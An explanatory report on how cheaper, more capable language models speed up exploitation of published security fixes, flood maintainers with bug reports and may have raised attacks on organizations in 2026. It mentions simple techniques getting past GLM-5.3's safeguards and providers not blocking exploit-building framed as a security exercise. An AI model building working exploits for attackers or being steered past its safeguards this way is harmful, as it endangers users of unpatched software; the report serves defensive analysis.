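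## Can defenders keep up when attacks come faster and in greater numbers?

A security fix can show attackers how to exploit the flaw it repairs. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what the developer changed, and then work backwards to an attack on people who have not yet updated. The time between a fix becoming public and the fix reaching users is the patch gap. An attack on a newly fixed flaw works only if:

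time to build the attack < time for the fix to reach users

Suppose a fix takes 19 days to reach users. An attacker whose tool takes 30 days to build an attack finishes too late. With a faster tool that builds the same attack in 12 hours, the attacker has more than 18 days to use it before the fix arrives. A test of ability with no time limit would give both tools the same score.

Building such attacks used to be slow work for specialists. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. The paper also cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

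Language models can now turn a published fix into a working exploit in hours. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave several of the company's models 18 published fixes for the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. The median patch gap for these fixes was 19 days. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organizations, built its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, which was sold to the public, built two with its safeguards turned off. The test used only this component, not the whole browser, which has other protections.

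Keeping source code secret did not prevent such attacks. Microsoft doesn't publish the code for Windows, but attackers can compare the program before and after an update. Given 21 Windows fixes, Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organization's devices, and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

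Releasing updates more often helps most against slow attackers. The table shows the share of fixes that an attacker could turn into an exploit before the next release, assuming fixes become public at a steady rate, each one ships in the next release and users install it immediately.

| Time to build the attack | Release every four weeks | Release every week | Release every day |
|---|---|---|---|
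| 14 days | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 48 hours | 93% | 71% | 0% |
| 12 hours | 98% | 93% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

Weekly releases would stop an attacker who needs two weeks but barely affect one who needs 12 hours. Extra speed also helps little once an attacker is already much faster than the release schedule. With weekly releases, cutting the work from 12 hours to one hour raises the share of fixes the attacker can exploit by only 6 percentage points. With daily releases, the same cut nearly doubles that share.

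### An open-weight model attacks Firefox

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether an unsophisticated attacker could win this race with a model that anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks against all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26.

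Mozilla publishes fixes in the source code of its Firefox browser before it ships them to users. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick, Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements and leaves out details of the flaws. For each version, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on release day. They told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then left it to recognize which changes concerned security, choose the flaws to use and build the attack on its own.

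The goal was a web page that, as soon as it loaded, would read a file from the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. A real attack of this kind could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. The tests ran offline, so no real users were at risk.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest success took about 12. If an attacker had to build a new attack for every weekly release, a year of attacks would cost about $52,000. A thirteenfold fall in price would reduce that to $4,000. The attacker would also need to get people to open the page, and cheaper AI helps less with that.

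The $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. That is at least $17,000 for each of six versions. A criminal starting from nothing might therefore pay much more than $1,000 for the first attack and closer to $1,000 for later ones that reuse the same setup.

The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Without it, Firefox's protections stopped the model from reading the visitor's files. KIberblick reports that GLM-5.3 found this flaw again in every attempt. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. The fix should make later attacks harder. A shorter patch gap would not have removed the second flaw, so the danger came from both the model's ability to find new flaws and its speed in exploiting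 published fixes.

GLM-5.3 failed to produce a similar attack on Google's Chrome browser, even after the researchers spent around $100,000 on computing. They caution that the attack might work with better instructions or a stronger model. Still, the failure shows that repeated attempts on a large budget don't succeed against every target.

Some people may already be watching for new fixes. KIberblick also mentions a developer of the programming language OCaml whose proposed security fix had been public for only ten minutes when someone scanned it.

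### From a restricted model to a free download

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "strikingly capable" at computer security. Anthropic reports that in a later test on 41 known flaws, it ran code of its own choosing on 21 of the targets. Only one other model did this at all, on two targets.

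Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Anyone could then download a model that was strong at building exploits, less than five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's September assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

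Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but other assessments also found that the model has strong hacking skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ranked GLM-5.3 above other open-weight models on cyber ability in an assessment published on September 17. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading closed models.

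GLM-5.3's main weakness was turning flaws into attacks. It about matched Mythos 5, a later restricted model from Anthropic, at finding and confirming flaws (84.5% against 83.8%), according to Z.ai's own scores, reported by Baptista and Chen of Reuters. But on a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%.

People who run open weights themselves can get around any safeguards, as CAISI noted in its report on the previous model, GLM-5.2. The attackers in Epoch AI's scenario would not have needed to do that, because no provider of GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked the task when the researchers described it as a security exercise.

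Most criminals could not have bought this level of ability at any price in April, but by October they could use it for about $1,000 per Firefox version. GLM-5.3 was a new model rather than an old one at a lower price, but it lowered the cost of an existing ability without having to raise peak capability.

### When reports arrive faster than people can read them

Cheap AI can also flood developers with reports of flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's count of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, or about nine per project. A large company can assign staff to nine new reports, but a project run by a few volunteers may take weeks to confirm and fix them all.

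Suppose a team can review 20 reports a week and receives 15. It keeps up. If cheap AI raises the number to 60, the backlog grows by 40 a week:

growth of backlog = reports received − reports reviewed

After ten weeks, 400 reports are waiting. If the team reads them in order, a report of a serious flaw that arrives now will wait 20 weeks. Meanwhile, an attacker with the same model may find the same flaw. Making the AI cheaper worsens the delay unless the team can also review reports faster.

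The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data between computers, faced this problem before the newest models appeared. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported that more than 15% of the security reports sent to the project used to describe real flaws, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. Many of the bad reports were AI-generated. The team went from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than 20. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports to remove the incentive to send in poor ones. The rewards had also attracted skilled researchers, so ending them risked losing some good reports.

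Automatic checks can make these queues much shorter. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes a search for new flaws in 60 software projects that produced 759 crashes. Only 35 still happened in the latest version of the software, and these revealed nine new flaws. At half an hour per crash, a person would need about 380 hours to examine all 759, or 42 hours per new flaw. A program could first rerun every crash on the latest version, leaving a person with less than 18 hours of work, or about two hours per flaw.

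A project could similarly require every report to include code that demonstrates the flaw, so that a computer can reject reports whose code doesn't work. This would not help with a flood of genuine reports, because someone would still have to decide which flaws matter most. A bad decision would leave users exposed for longer.

The methods defenders use to decide which flaws to fix first may also be out of date. Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and it had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and gained full control of the machine through one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Triggering a flaw is only a step towards an attack, so most of the ratings could still be right for many attackers. But a team that postpones fixing every flaw with a low rating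 may be relying on an estimate of how hard the flaw is for a person to exploit.

Companies have a similar problem with alerts from software that monitors their networks. If attackers make ten times as many attempts, the software may produce ten times as many alerts, while the number of people who investigate them stays the same. AI can sort the alerts first, but it has to be accurate. Suppose 10,000 alerts arrive in a day, 10 of them from real attacks. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would leave people with about 109 alerts to check, nine of them real. With 100,000 alerts and the same proportion of real attacks, they would have about 1,090 to check.

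### How cheaper models help defenders

The same abilities let defenders find flaws first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave trusted organizations early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Pilz and colleagues, cited in the first section, similarly argue that those with the best models can find and fix weaknesses before others exploit them. In this case, defenders had a few months before a comparable model became public.

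Open-weight models help defenders too. Z.ai released OpenVuln alongside GLM-5.3, which the service uses to scan software for flaws. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) notes that open-weight models are often much cheaper to run than closed ones. Projects that could not afford regular security reviews may now be able to pay for automated ones.

Developers usually have an advantage over attackers because they can scan new code before anyone else has it. Suppose a new version of a program contains 100 flaws that a particular model could find. The developer runs the model before release and finds and fixes 90 of them. An attacker who later runs the same model can exploit at most the remaining ten. Each fix also protects everyone who installs it, so the developer pays once to stop many attackers. Cheaper scanning may therefore help developers who scan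 every release more than it helps attackers.

This advantage depends on the developer finding most of the flaws and having time to fix them. Even then, an attacker may need only one of the ten that remain. If the developer has time to fix only 30 of the 90 before release, 70 remain for the attacker to find.

Developers can also shorten the patch gap. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Mozilla previously released its smaller updates monthly, so attackers now have much less time. Ament and colleagues warn that weekly releases may still be too slow, since GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

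Developers can also keep a fix private until users can install it, as Ament and colleagues recommend. They also recommend moving fixes more quickly from test versions of software to the main release, and not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Open-source projects may find it harder to work privately, because outside contributors normally review changes in public. Even for closed software, privacy only delays attackers. Once Microsoft ships an update, an attacker can study it before everyone has installed it.

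AI can find software flaws and also write fixes for them. If a person takes a day to write a fix and a model drafts one for $5, a small team can attempt many more. Automatic tests can reject drafts that fail to remove the flaw or that break known features. But a faulty update can cause damage on every machine that installs it, so someone may have to understand an unfamiliar fix before approving it, which reduces the saving.

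In the longer term, defenders can prevent flaws from occurring. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving critical software to programming languages such as Rust, which rule out many common memory errors, and adding protections that block whole types of attack. Each prevented flaw is one fewer to report and fix, with one fewer update to install. But rewriting old software takes time, so these measures do little for someone who has to install an urgent update this week.

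### Why the gains are uneven

Attackers and defenders can both buy more computing power to help them find flaws, but defenders also have to test each fix, release it and get people to install it. The next table gives invented times for each stage, assuming that AI makes finding flaws and writing fixes ten times faster.

| Stage | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 20 days | 2 days |
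| Write the fix | 5 days | 0.5 days |
| Test the fix | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait for the next release | 7 days | 7 days |
| Install the update | 11 days | 11 days |
| Total | 50 days | 27.5 days |

The whole process takes little more than half as long, which helps if an attacker is looking for the same unpublished flaw. But if the fix is public as soon as it is written, the patch gap is 25 days in both cases. Keeping the fix private until release would reduce the gap to 11 days, even without AI. A developer who used AI to find more flaws without changing the later stages would publish more fixes, and attackers would have 25 days to exploit the flaw that each one reveals.

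Automated testing can reduce some of this delay. If tests took one day instead of seven and releases came daily, the process would take 15.5 days with AI, but installation would still account for 11 days. Often an update isn't installed until a person restarts a computer, or until an organization checks that the update won't interrupt its work.

An attacker has fewer of these stages to wait for, because an attack only has to work against at least some of its intended victims. If it crashes half of the target machines, the attacker may still profit from the rest, while a developer whose update crashed even a small share of its users' machines would have a serious problem. But Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers also need time and resources to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection.

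Well-maintained browsers are therefore among the easiest programs to defend. They install updates automatically, their developers can scan each new version, and weekly releases limit how long an attack remains useful. Many other programs and devices lack at least some of these advantages. According to KIberblick, Epoch AI's researchers were especially worried about phone operating systems and router software, where updates often take weeks or months to arrive. Factory control systems and medical devices may have to wait for planned maintenance because they can't stop running at short notice. Other devices accept updates only from their manufacturer, which may be slow to provide them.

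Cheap attacks make these delays more dangerous. When attacks cost less, even an old router model with few remaining users can be worth attacking, like the little-used browser extensions in the last section. The manufacturer may have no reason to fix a product it no longer sells. AI could write a fix for a few dollars, but owners would still need a safe way to install it.

Many organizations are slow to install fixes. Most businesses in the UK survey from the last section had no policy of installing security updates within two weeks. An attacker who needs 12 hours to prepare an attack could therefore have many days to use it against them, even if the software's developer released a fix immediately.

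Defenders can probably keep up where one organization controls the software, updates it automatically, and fixes flaws about as fast as AI finds them. Small open-source projects and owners of devices that are hard to update are more likely to fall behind. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall, and their experiment could not have settled the question because it measured only the attacker's side. Blanco cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, although its weights had been available for little more than a month by then.

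## Do attack records show more harm so far?

In November 2026 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Many security companies also had far more work in October than a year earlier. But polls of American adults in June and September found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. These results can all be right because they cover different victims and months.

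### The UK agency's warning

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents run hacking tools. Security testers designed these frameworks to look for weaknesses in systems they had permission to attack, but criminals now use them. The most prominent is Artex, which attackers reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

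The agents quickly try one weakness after another across all of an organization's internet-connected systems. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers access they could use later.

The post is the closest thing to an official statement that AI can do more harm by getting cheaper and faster. The NCSC found changes in speed, scale, persistence and cost, but none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and the agents' tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability". The agency attributes the lower cost largely to the wide availability of frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to commercial models. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, the agency similarly expects AI to make attackers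 faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

Suppose a company has 200 systems on the internet and has left a password exposed on one of them. An intruder with time to check 20 has a 10% chance of finding it. A cheap AI agent can check all 200 and will find the password, even if the agent is no better than the intruder at examining any one system.

The post is weaker evidence about price alone, because the NCSC also describes the frameworks as "an uplift in capability" and calls the open models capable as well as cheap. The NCSC's point about no new capability applies to the tools and the weaknesses, but the models running those tools may have improved. Deciding which tool to run next is an ability, and the best open-weight models had recently become better at it.

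### What organizations reported

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recorded 1,371 cyber incidents between July and September 2026, more than in any previous quarter. The figure is provisional, though such figures rarely change much (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*). The ICO put most of the incidents in a catch-all category, so the data doesn't show what the attackers did.

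Ransomware reports to the ICO fell from 1,253 in 2023 to 620 in 2025 and 321 in the first nine months of 2026. The fall may reflect a change of method. Some gangs now steal data and threaten to publish it without encrypting anything, and it is unclear whether the ICO counts that as ransomware. Gangs name their victims on websites known as leak sites. Sophos, a security firm, counted more than 1,200 new names in October, its highest monthly total and nearly two-thirds more than a year earlier.

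Reuters surveyed 16 firms that respond to attacks, sell security technology or insure against losses. Many estimated October's increase at 30% to 100%, compared with either October 2025 or the rest of 2026. The table gives some of the results from Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

| Firm | What it counted | Change in October 2026 |
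|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls for help from regular customers | Five times as many |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Three times as many |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41%, with severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% |
| Sophos and Huntress | Incidents | Flat |

On October 29, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. Some British firms were also refusing clients, while others told Martin that they were busy but not overwhelmed. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) summarizes the Reuters survey as showing that breaches doubled, but a doubling is the top of the range that many firms gave.

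These firms sell protection against the attacks they count, so they have a commercial interest in reporting a surge. Their counts also depend on how many customers they have. A firm with 40% more customers than last year would handle about 40% more incidents even if the risk to each customer had not changed.

Counting requests for help can exaggerate the increase further. If 100 victims each call one firm, and half are turned away and call a second, firms receive 150 requests. Counting completed cases can understate the increase, because a firm that is already full can't take on more cases however many attacks there are. Sophos's caseload was flat in the same month that it counted a record number of names on leak sites.

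Security staff can also get busier without more attacks succeeding. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes defenders dealing with attacks, newly found vulnerabilities and false alarms all at once. *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that one automated system confirmed 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects within two months. Someone has to deal with those flaws even if no attacker finds them.

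### What individuals reported

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked US adults about cyber incidents in June and September. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports no detectable increase in incidents since June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.

How small an increase the polls could detect depends on how many people took part and how common incidents were. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,747 adults for another Epoch AI poll in July, and Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) gives a sample of 2,015 for October. With n people in each of two polls and an average share p reporting an incident:

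smallest detectable rise ≈ 2.5 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The factor of 2.5 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise at the 90% confidence level that Epoch AI uses for its polls. The next table shows the result for several possible starting points, assuming 2,000 people in each poll.

| Share of adults affected in June | Smallest detectable rise | Rise relative to June |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 points | 63% |
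| 5% | 1.9 points | 37% |
| 10% | 2.5 points | 25% |
| 20% | 3.2 points | 16% |

The real thresholds are probably higher, because pollsters weight some answers more than others to make the sample match the population, which reduces precision. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.91 points for a survey of 4,682 adults, while a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 1.43 points. A similar loss of precision in the Epoch AI polls would raise each threshold by about a third.

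If 5% of adults had an incident in June, the polls would almost certainly have detected a doubling by September, but they could easily have missed a 30% rise. The claim in the title of Edelman's article that adults are "no more likely" to face incidents is therefore a little stronger than the evidence. The share of adults affected also wouldn't change if the same people were attacked more often or lost more money each time.

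### Why the results differ

| Source of the figures | Months covered | Whom they cover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI and Ipsos | June and September | US adults | No detectable rise |
| ICO | July to September | UK organizations | Record quarter |
| NCSC | Since September | Organizations in several sectors | "Marked rise" |
| Reuters survey | October | Firms' customers in several countries | Up 30% to 100% at many firms |
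| Sophos leak-site count | October | Organizations named by gangs | Up by nearly two-thirds |

Timing explains some of the difference, because the largest reported increases were in October, after both polls. On September 22, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Earlier in the year, the rate of the most serious incidents in the UK had also barely changed since October 2025, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026).

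However, the ICO's record quarter began in July, and people could not download GLM-5.3 until the end of August. Martin gives figures for four sectors: retail and manufacturing, charities, technology and telecommunications, and education and childcare. Together they reported 495 incidents in the second quarter and 676 in the third, a 37% increase. If July and August had matched the second quarter's monthly average, September would have needed more than twice that average to bring the total to 676. Some of the increase therefore probably came before the model's release. Rafe Pilling of Sophos also describes a steady rise throughout the year in the number of British victims listed on leak sites.

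The difference between organizations and individuals probably matters too. The agents that the NCSC describes attack online services, which most individuals don't run. If criminals steal a company's customer records, the customers may not know when a pollster calls. Individuals are more likely to notice scams, but AI-written phishing was already so cheap by 2024 that later price cuts would have saved scammers little. It is therefore plausible that attacks on companies rose without a detectable rise among individuals.

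Official counts depend more on reporting habits than polls do. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) describes two surveys in which few scam victims had reported to the federal government or local police. Polls avoid this problem by asking people directly, although people may forget an incident or never discover it. The ICO's figures include only incidents that organizations discover and report.

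If organizations had simply become more willing to report incidents, their reports of ordinary mistakes should have risen too. The ICO received a record 4,604 reports of data security incidents in the third quarter, of which 3,233 were non-cyber incidents, such as emails sent to the wrong person. A rise in non-cyber reports would point to a change in reporting habits, since cheap AI doesn't cause employees to misaddress emails. But the record total doesn't show whether non-cyber reports rose, because the rise in cyber incidents could account for the whole increase.

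Better detection could have raised the counts too. The NCSC says agentic frameworks are currently "noisy", so defenders can spot them easily. An agent that tries hundreds of known weaknesses may set off an alarm that a careful human intruder would avoid. Easier detection could also explain why Rapid7 handled many more minor intrusions but no more severe ones. It is a poor explanation for the leak-site figures, because the criminals publish their victims' names themselves. Gangs can exaggerate, though, and Pilling calls the data an "imperfect metric".

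The evidence suggests that attacks on organizations increased in the autumn of 2026, but it doesn't support a precise figure. It is even harder to tell how much extra harm they did, because one large theft could do more damage than thousands of minor intrusions. On October 29, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and most of these datasets would count that theft as one incident.

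Attackers also seem to have struggled to turn all their break-ins into money. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters that an American company agreed to pay a ransom, but the gang replied that it was too busy and asked the company to wait. This is only one case, but it fits the earlier argument that break-ins can grow faster than ransom payments.

### Did lower prices cause the increase?

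Prices fell just as more capable models became available. OpenAI cut prices for GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol in the summer, weeks before GLM-5.3's release. An attacker who replaced an older open-weight model with GLM-5.3 might have cut costs and gained capability at the same time. It's impossible to tell from the total number of attacks whether lower costs or greater capability mattered more.

The best models also improved. On December 1, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC told organizations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, although nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC's announcement came after the October surge, but stronger models had come out throughout the year. Even if attackers had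 stolen or resold access to such models, the NCSC's evidence of old weaknesses and ordinary tools suggests most of the attacks it saw did not depend on the newest abilities.

Most incident data isn't detailed enough to separate cost from capability. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cites Verizon's finding that attackers got in through software vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, up from 20% the year before. That share could have risen because there were more of these breaches or because there were fewer of other kinds. The percentages also don't show whether the attackers used AI, or what it cost them.

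Public statements that an attack "used AI" have the same limitation. According to Kobie, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham said this about an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and the Canadian government said AI attacks had hit its systems. To judge the effect of price, an investigator would also need to know which model the attackers used and whether they could have afforded the attack a year earlier.

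Developers can see which of their own models people misuse. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But this period ended before the autumn surge, and the data covers only one company's customers, not people who run open-weight models themselves.

Better records would list the model used in each attack, the price the attacker paid and the age of the weakness. The next table shows the pattern that would point to each possible cause.

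| Main cause | Model used | Price paid | Age of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | One that could already do the job | Fell shortly before attacks rose | Mostly months or years |
| More capable models | A newer one | Similar or higher | More unknown or recently fixed flaws |
| Better frameworks | Old and new models | Little change | Mostly months or years |

No single column in the attack records would be enough to answer the question. For example, if attackers started exploiting flaws within hours of a fix, their model might have become faster without becoming able to build more difficult attacks. Resold access may also be much cheaper than a provider's list price, so investigators would need to know what the attacker paid.

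A price cut on an unchanged model gives the clearest test. Suppose OpenAI had found 100 hacking attempts a week with Luna before its price cut and 300 afterward. With a similar model whose price stayed the same, attempts rose from 100 to 150. Misuse of the second model grew by half, so something other than Luna's price was probably raising attacks generally. Adjusting for that growth leaves a doubling that the price cut might explain:

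(300 ÷ 100) ÷ (150 ÷ 100) = 2

Some attackers might have switched to Luna because it was cheaper. If 50 of Luna's weekly attempts would otherwise have used the second model, the counts without switching would have been 250 and 200. By the same calculation, the price cut would then have raised attempts by 25% instead of doubling them. A developer would therefore have to track misuse across several models, including its competitors'.

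To identify an open-weight model, investigators would need evidence from the attacker's computer or from the company that rented it out. The age of the weakness the attacker used is easier to record. The victim's logs may show how the attacker got in, and if it was through a known software flaw, the date of the fix is usually public. Response firms could record the weakness's age in each case without identifying the model, and compare October's attacks with those from before the price cuts.

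## How many agents does cheap inference put to work?

Lower prices also let people run more agents for ordinary work, such as writing code, and those agents can cause harm by mistake.

A price cut raises total spending if use grows by more than enough to offset it. A company that buys 100 million tokens at $2 per million spends $200. If the price halves and the company buys 150 million tokens, it spends $150. If it buys 300 million, it spends $300. Economists call the strength of this response the price elasticity of demand. When elasticity is constant:

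growth in use = (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity

The table applies this to a thirteenfold fall in price, about a year's fall at Roodman's average rate.

| Elasticity | Growth in use | Effect on spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6-fold | Falls by 72% |
| 1 | 13-fold | No change |
| 1.2 | 22-fold | Rises by 67% |
| 1.5 | 47-fold | Rises 3.6-fold |

Use grows in every row, so cheaper inference means more agent work even when customers spend less. When elasticity is above 1, customers also spend more, which gives AI companies a reason to buy more chips.

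### Spending in 2026

Spending rose as prices fell in 2026. Vercel, a company that passes requests from apps to AI developers, publishes monthly figures on what its customers pay. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reproduces a Vercel chart in which the average cost per token had fallen to 43.3% of its April level by the October edition, while total spending had increased. Customers must therefore have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports a similar fall in another price index, from over $2 per million tokens in June to 99 cents on September 5.

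Falling prices were not the only reason token use grew. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that in July the average price fell 13.6% and spending rose 37%, which means customers used about 59% more tokens. If the price cut explained all of that growth, the elasticity of demand would be about 3, which is very high. But in May, customers used 20% more tokens than in April even though they paid almost 20% more for each one. Woolf's explanation is that models are improving faster than they are getting cheaper.

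The average price also falls when customers move routine work to a cheaper model, even if no developer has cut its rates. In May, DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens rose from under 1% to 17%, while its share of spending stayed near 1%.

OpenAI's researchers use far more AI than they did a year ago. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. A November report from OpenAI put the median at $2,400, about four times as much. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports daily use of up to $23,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports a growth rate that would quadruple use in two months.

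These figures are weak evidence of how ordinary customers respond to price, because OpenAI's researchers don't pay for their own use. Their use was also growing before the summer price cuts. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median researcher's use was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Willison guesses that a jump in July came from access to a better model.

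OpenAI also measured how long its agents ran. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. That is almost 25 hours, or about one agent running around the clock for each researcher. Before June, the organization used less agent time than human time.

### From memory chips to agents

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarize an Epoch AI estimate of how many agents the world's new chips could run. The estimate starts from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because a shortage of it limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 give a number of processors, counted as if all were Nvidia GB300s. The remaining step is a multiplication:

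agents running at once = number of processors × agents per processor

An agent here means one continuously running session of a model. According to Stewart, cheap inference puts about 30 to 170 million agents to work with the most capable models, and about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model. Each agent works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee, so the 1.9 billion agents would work as many hours as about 8 billion employees.

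Both answers assume the same hardware, and the larger is 11 to 63 times the smaller only because each DeepSeek agent takes up less of a chip. Switching to a cheaper model can therefore multiply the number of agents without new data centers, although each agent may be less capable.

Cheap models are also becoming more capable. The same chips could run 30 to 60 million Claude Fable 5 agents, the bottom of the range for top models, or 32 to 63 times as many DeepSeek V4 Pro agents. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given score a little over threefold a year. If agents per chip rose at that rate, a model as capable as Fable 5 would need as little hardware as DeepSeek V4 Pro in three to four years. The thirteenfold annual fall in price doesn't apply here because it includes the effects of cheaper chips and stronger competition, neither of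 which lets an existing chip run more agents.

The totals describe what the hardware could support if all of it ran agents nonstop. But developers need many of the chips for training and research, and delays in building data centers could postpone the use of others. If only a fifth of the computing power served customers' agents, it would support 6 to 34 million agents on top models, or 380 million on DeepSeek V4 Pro. A system can also support more agents if each one runs more slowly. Artificial Analysis's test of agents per system, for example, sets targets of 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

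Li and Bye see the key uncertainty as whether demand will grow fast enough to use this capacity and avoid a glut of agents. They calculate that using a fifth of the computing power to serve paying customers at current prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. At current prices, that would pay for 19% to 38% of the capacity set aside for customers. A reader, Duane McMullen, objected that prices are unlikely to stay at current levels. Lower prices would put more of the idle agents to work, but would increase revenue only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1.

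In May, Epoch AI warned of the opposite problem, a token shortage that could push up the price of the best models. It estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply them only 3.4-fold. Even Li's later estimate, that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, is less than half the growth in demand. But demand may not keep growing tenfold a year, so these estimates don't settle whether there will be too many agents or too few.

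### Rare failures become routine

A serious error that happens once in a million tasks is hard to notice when agents do 10,000 tasks a day, because it happens about once every hundred days. At a billion tasks a day, it happens about a thousand times daily. The table also shows how reliable agents would have to be to keep such errors to one every hundred days.

| Tasks a day | Errors at one per million tasks | Rate needed for one error every 100 days |
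|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One every 100 days | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | One a day | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 billion | 1,000 a day | 1 in 100 billion |

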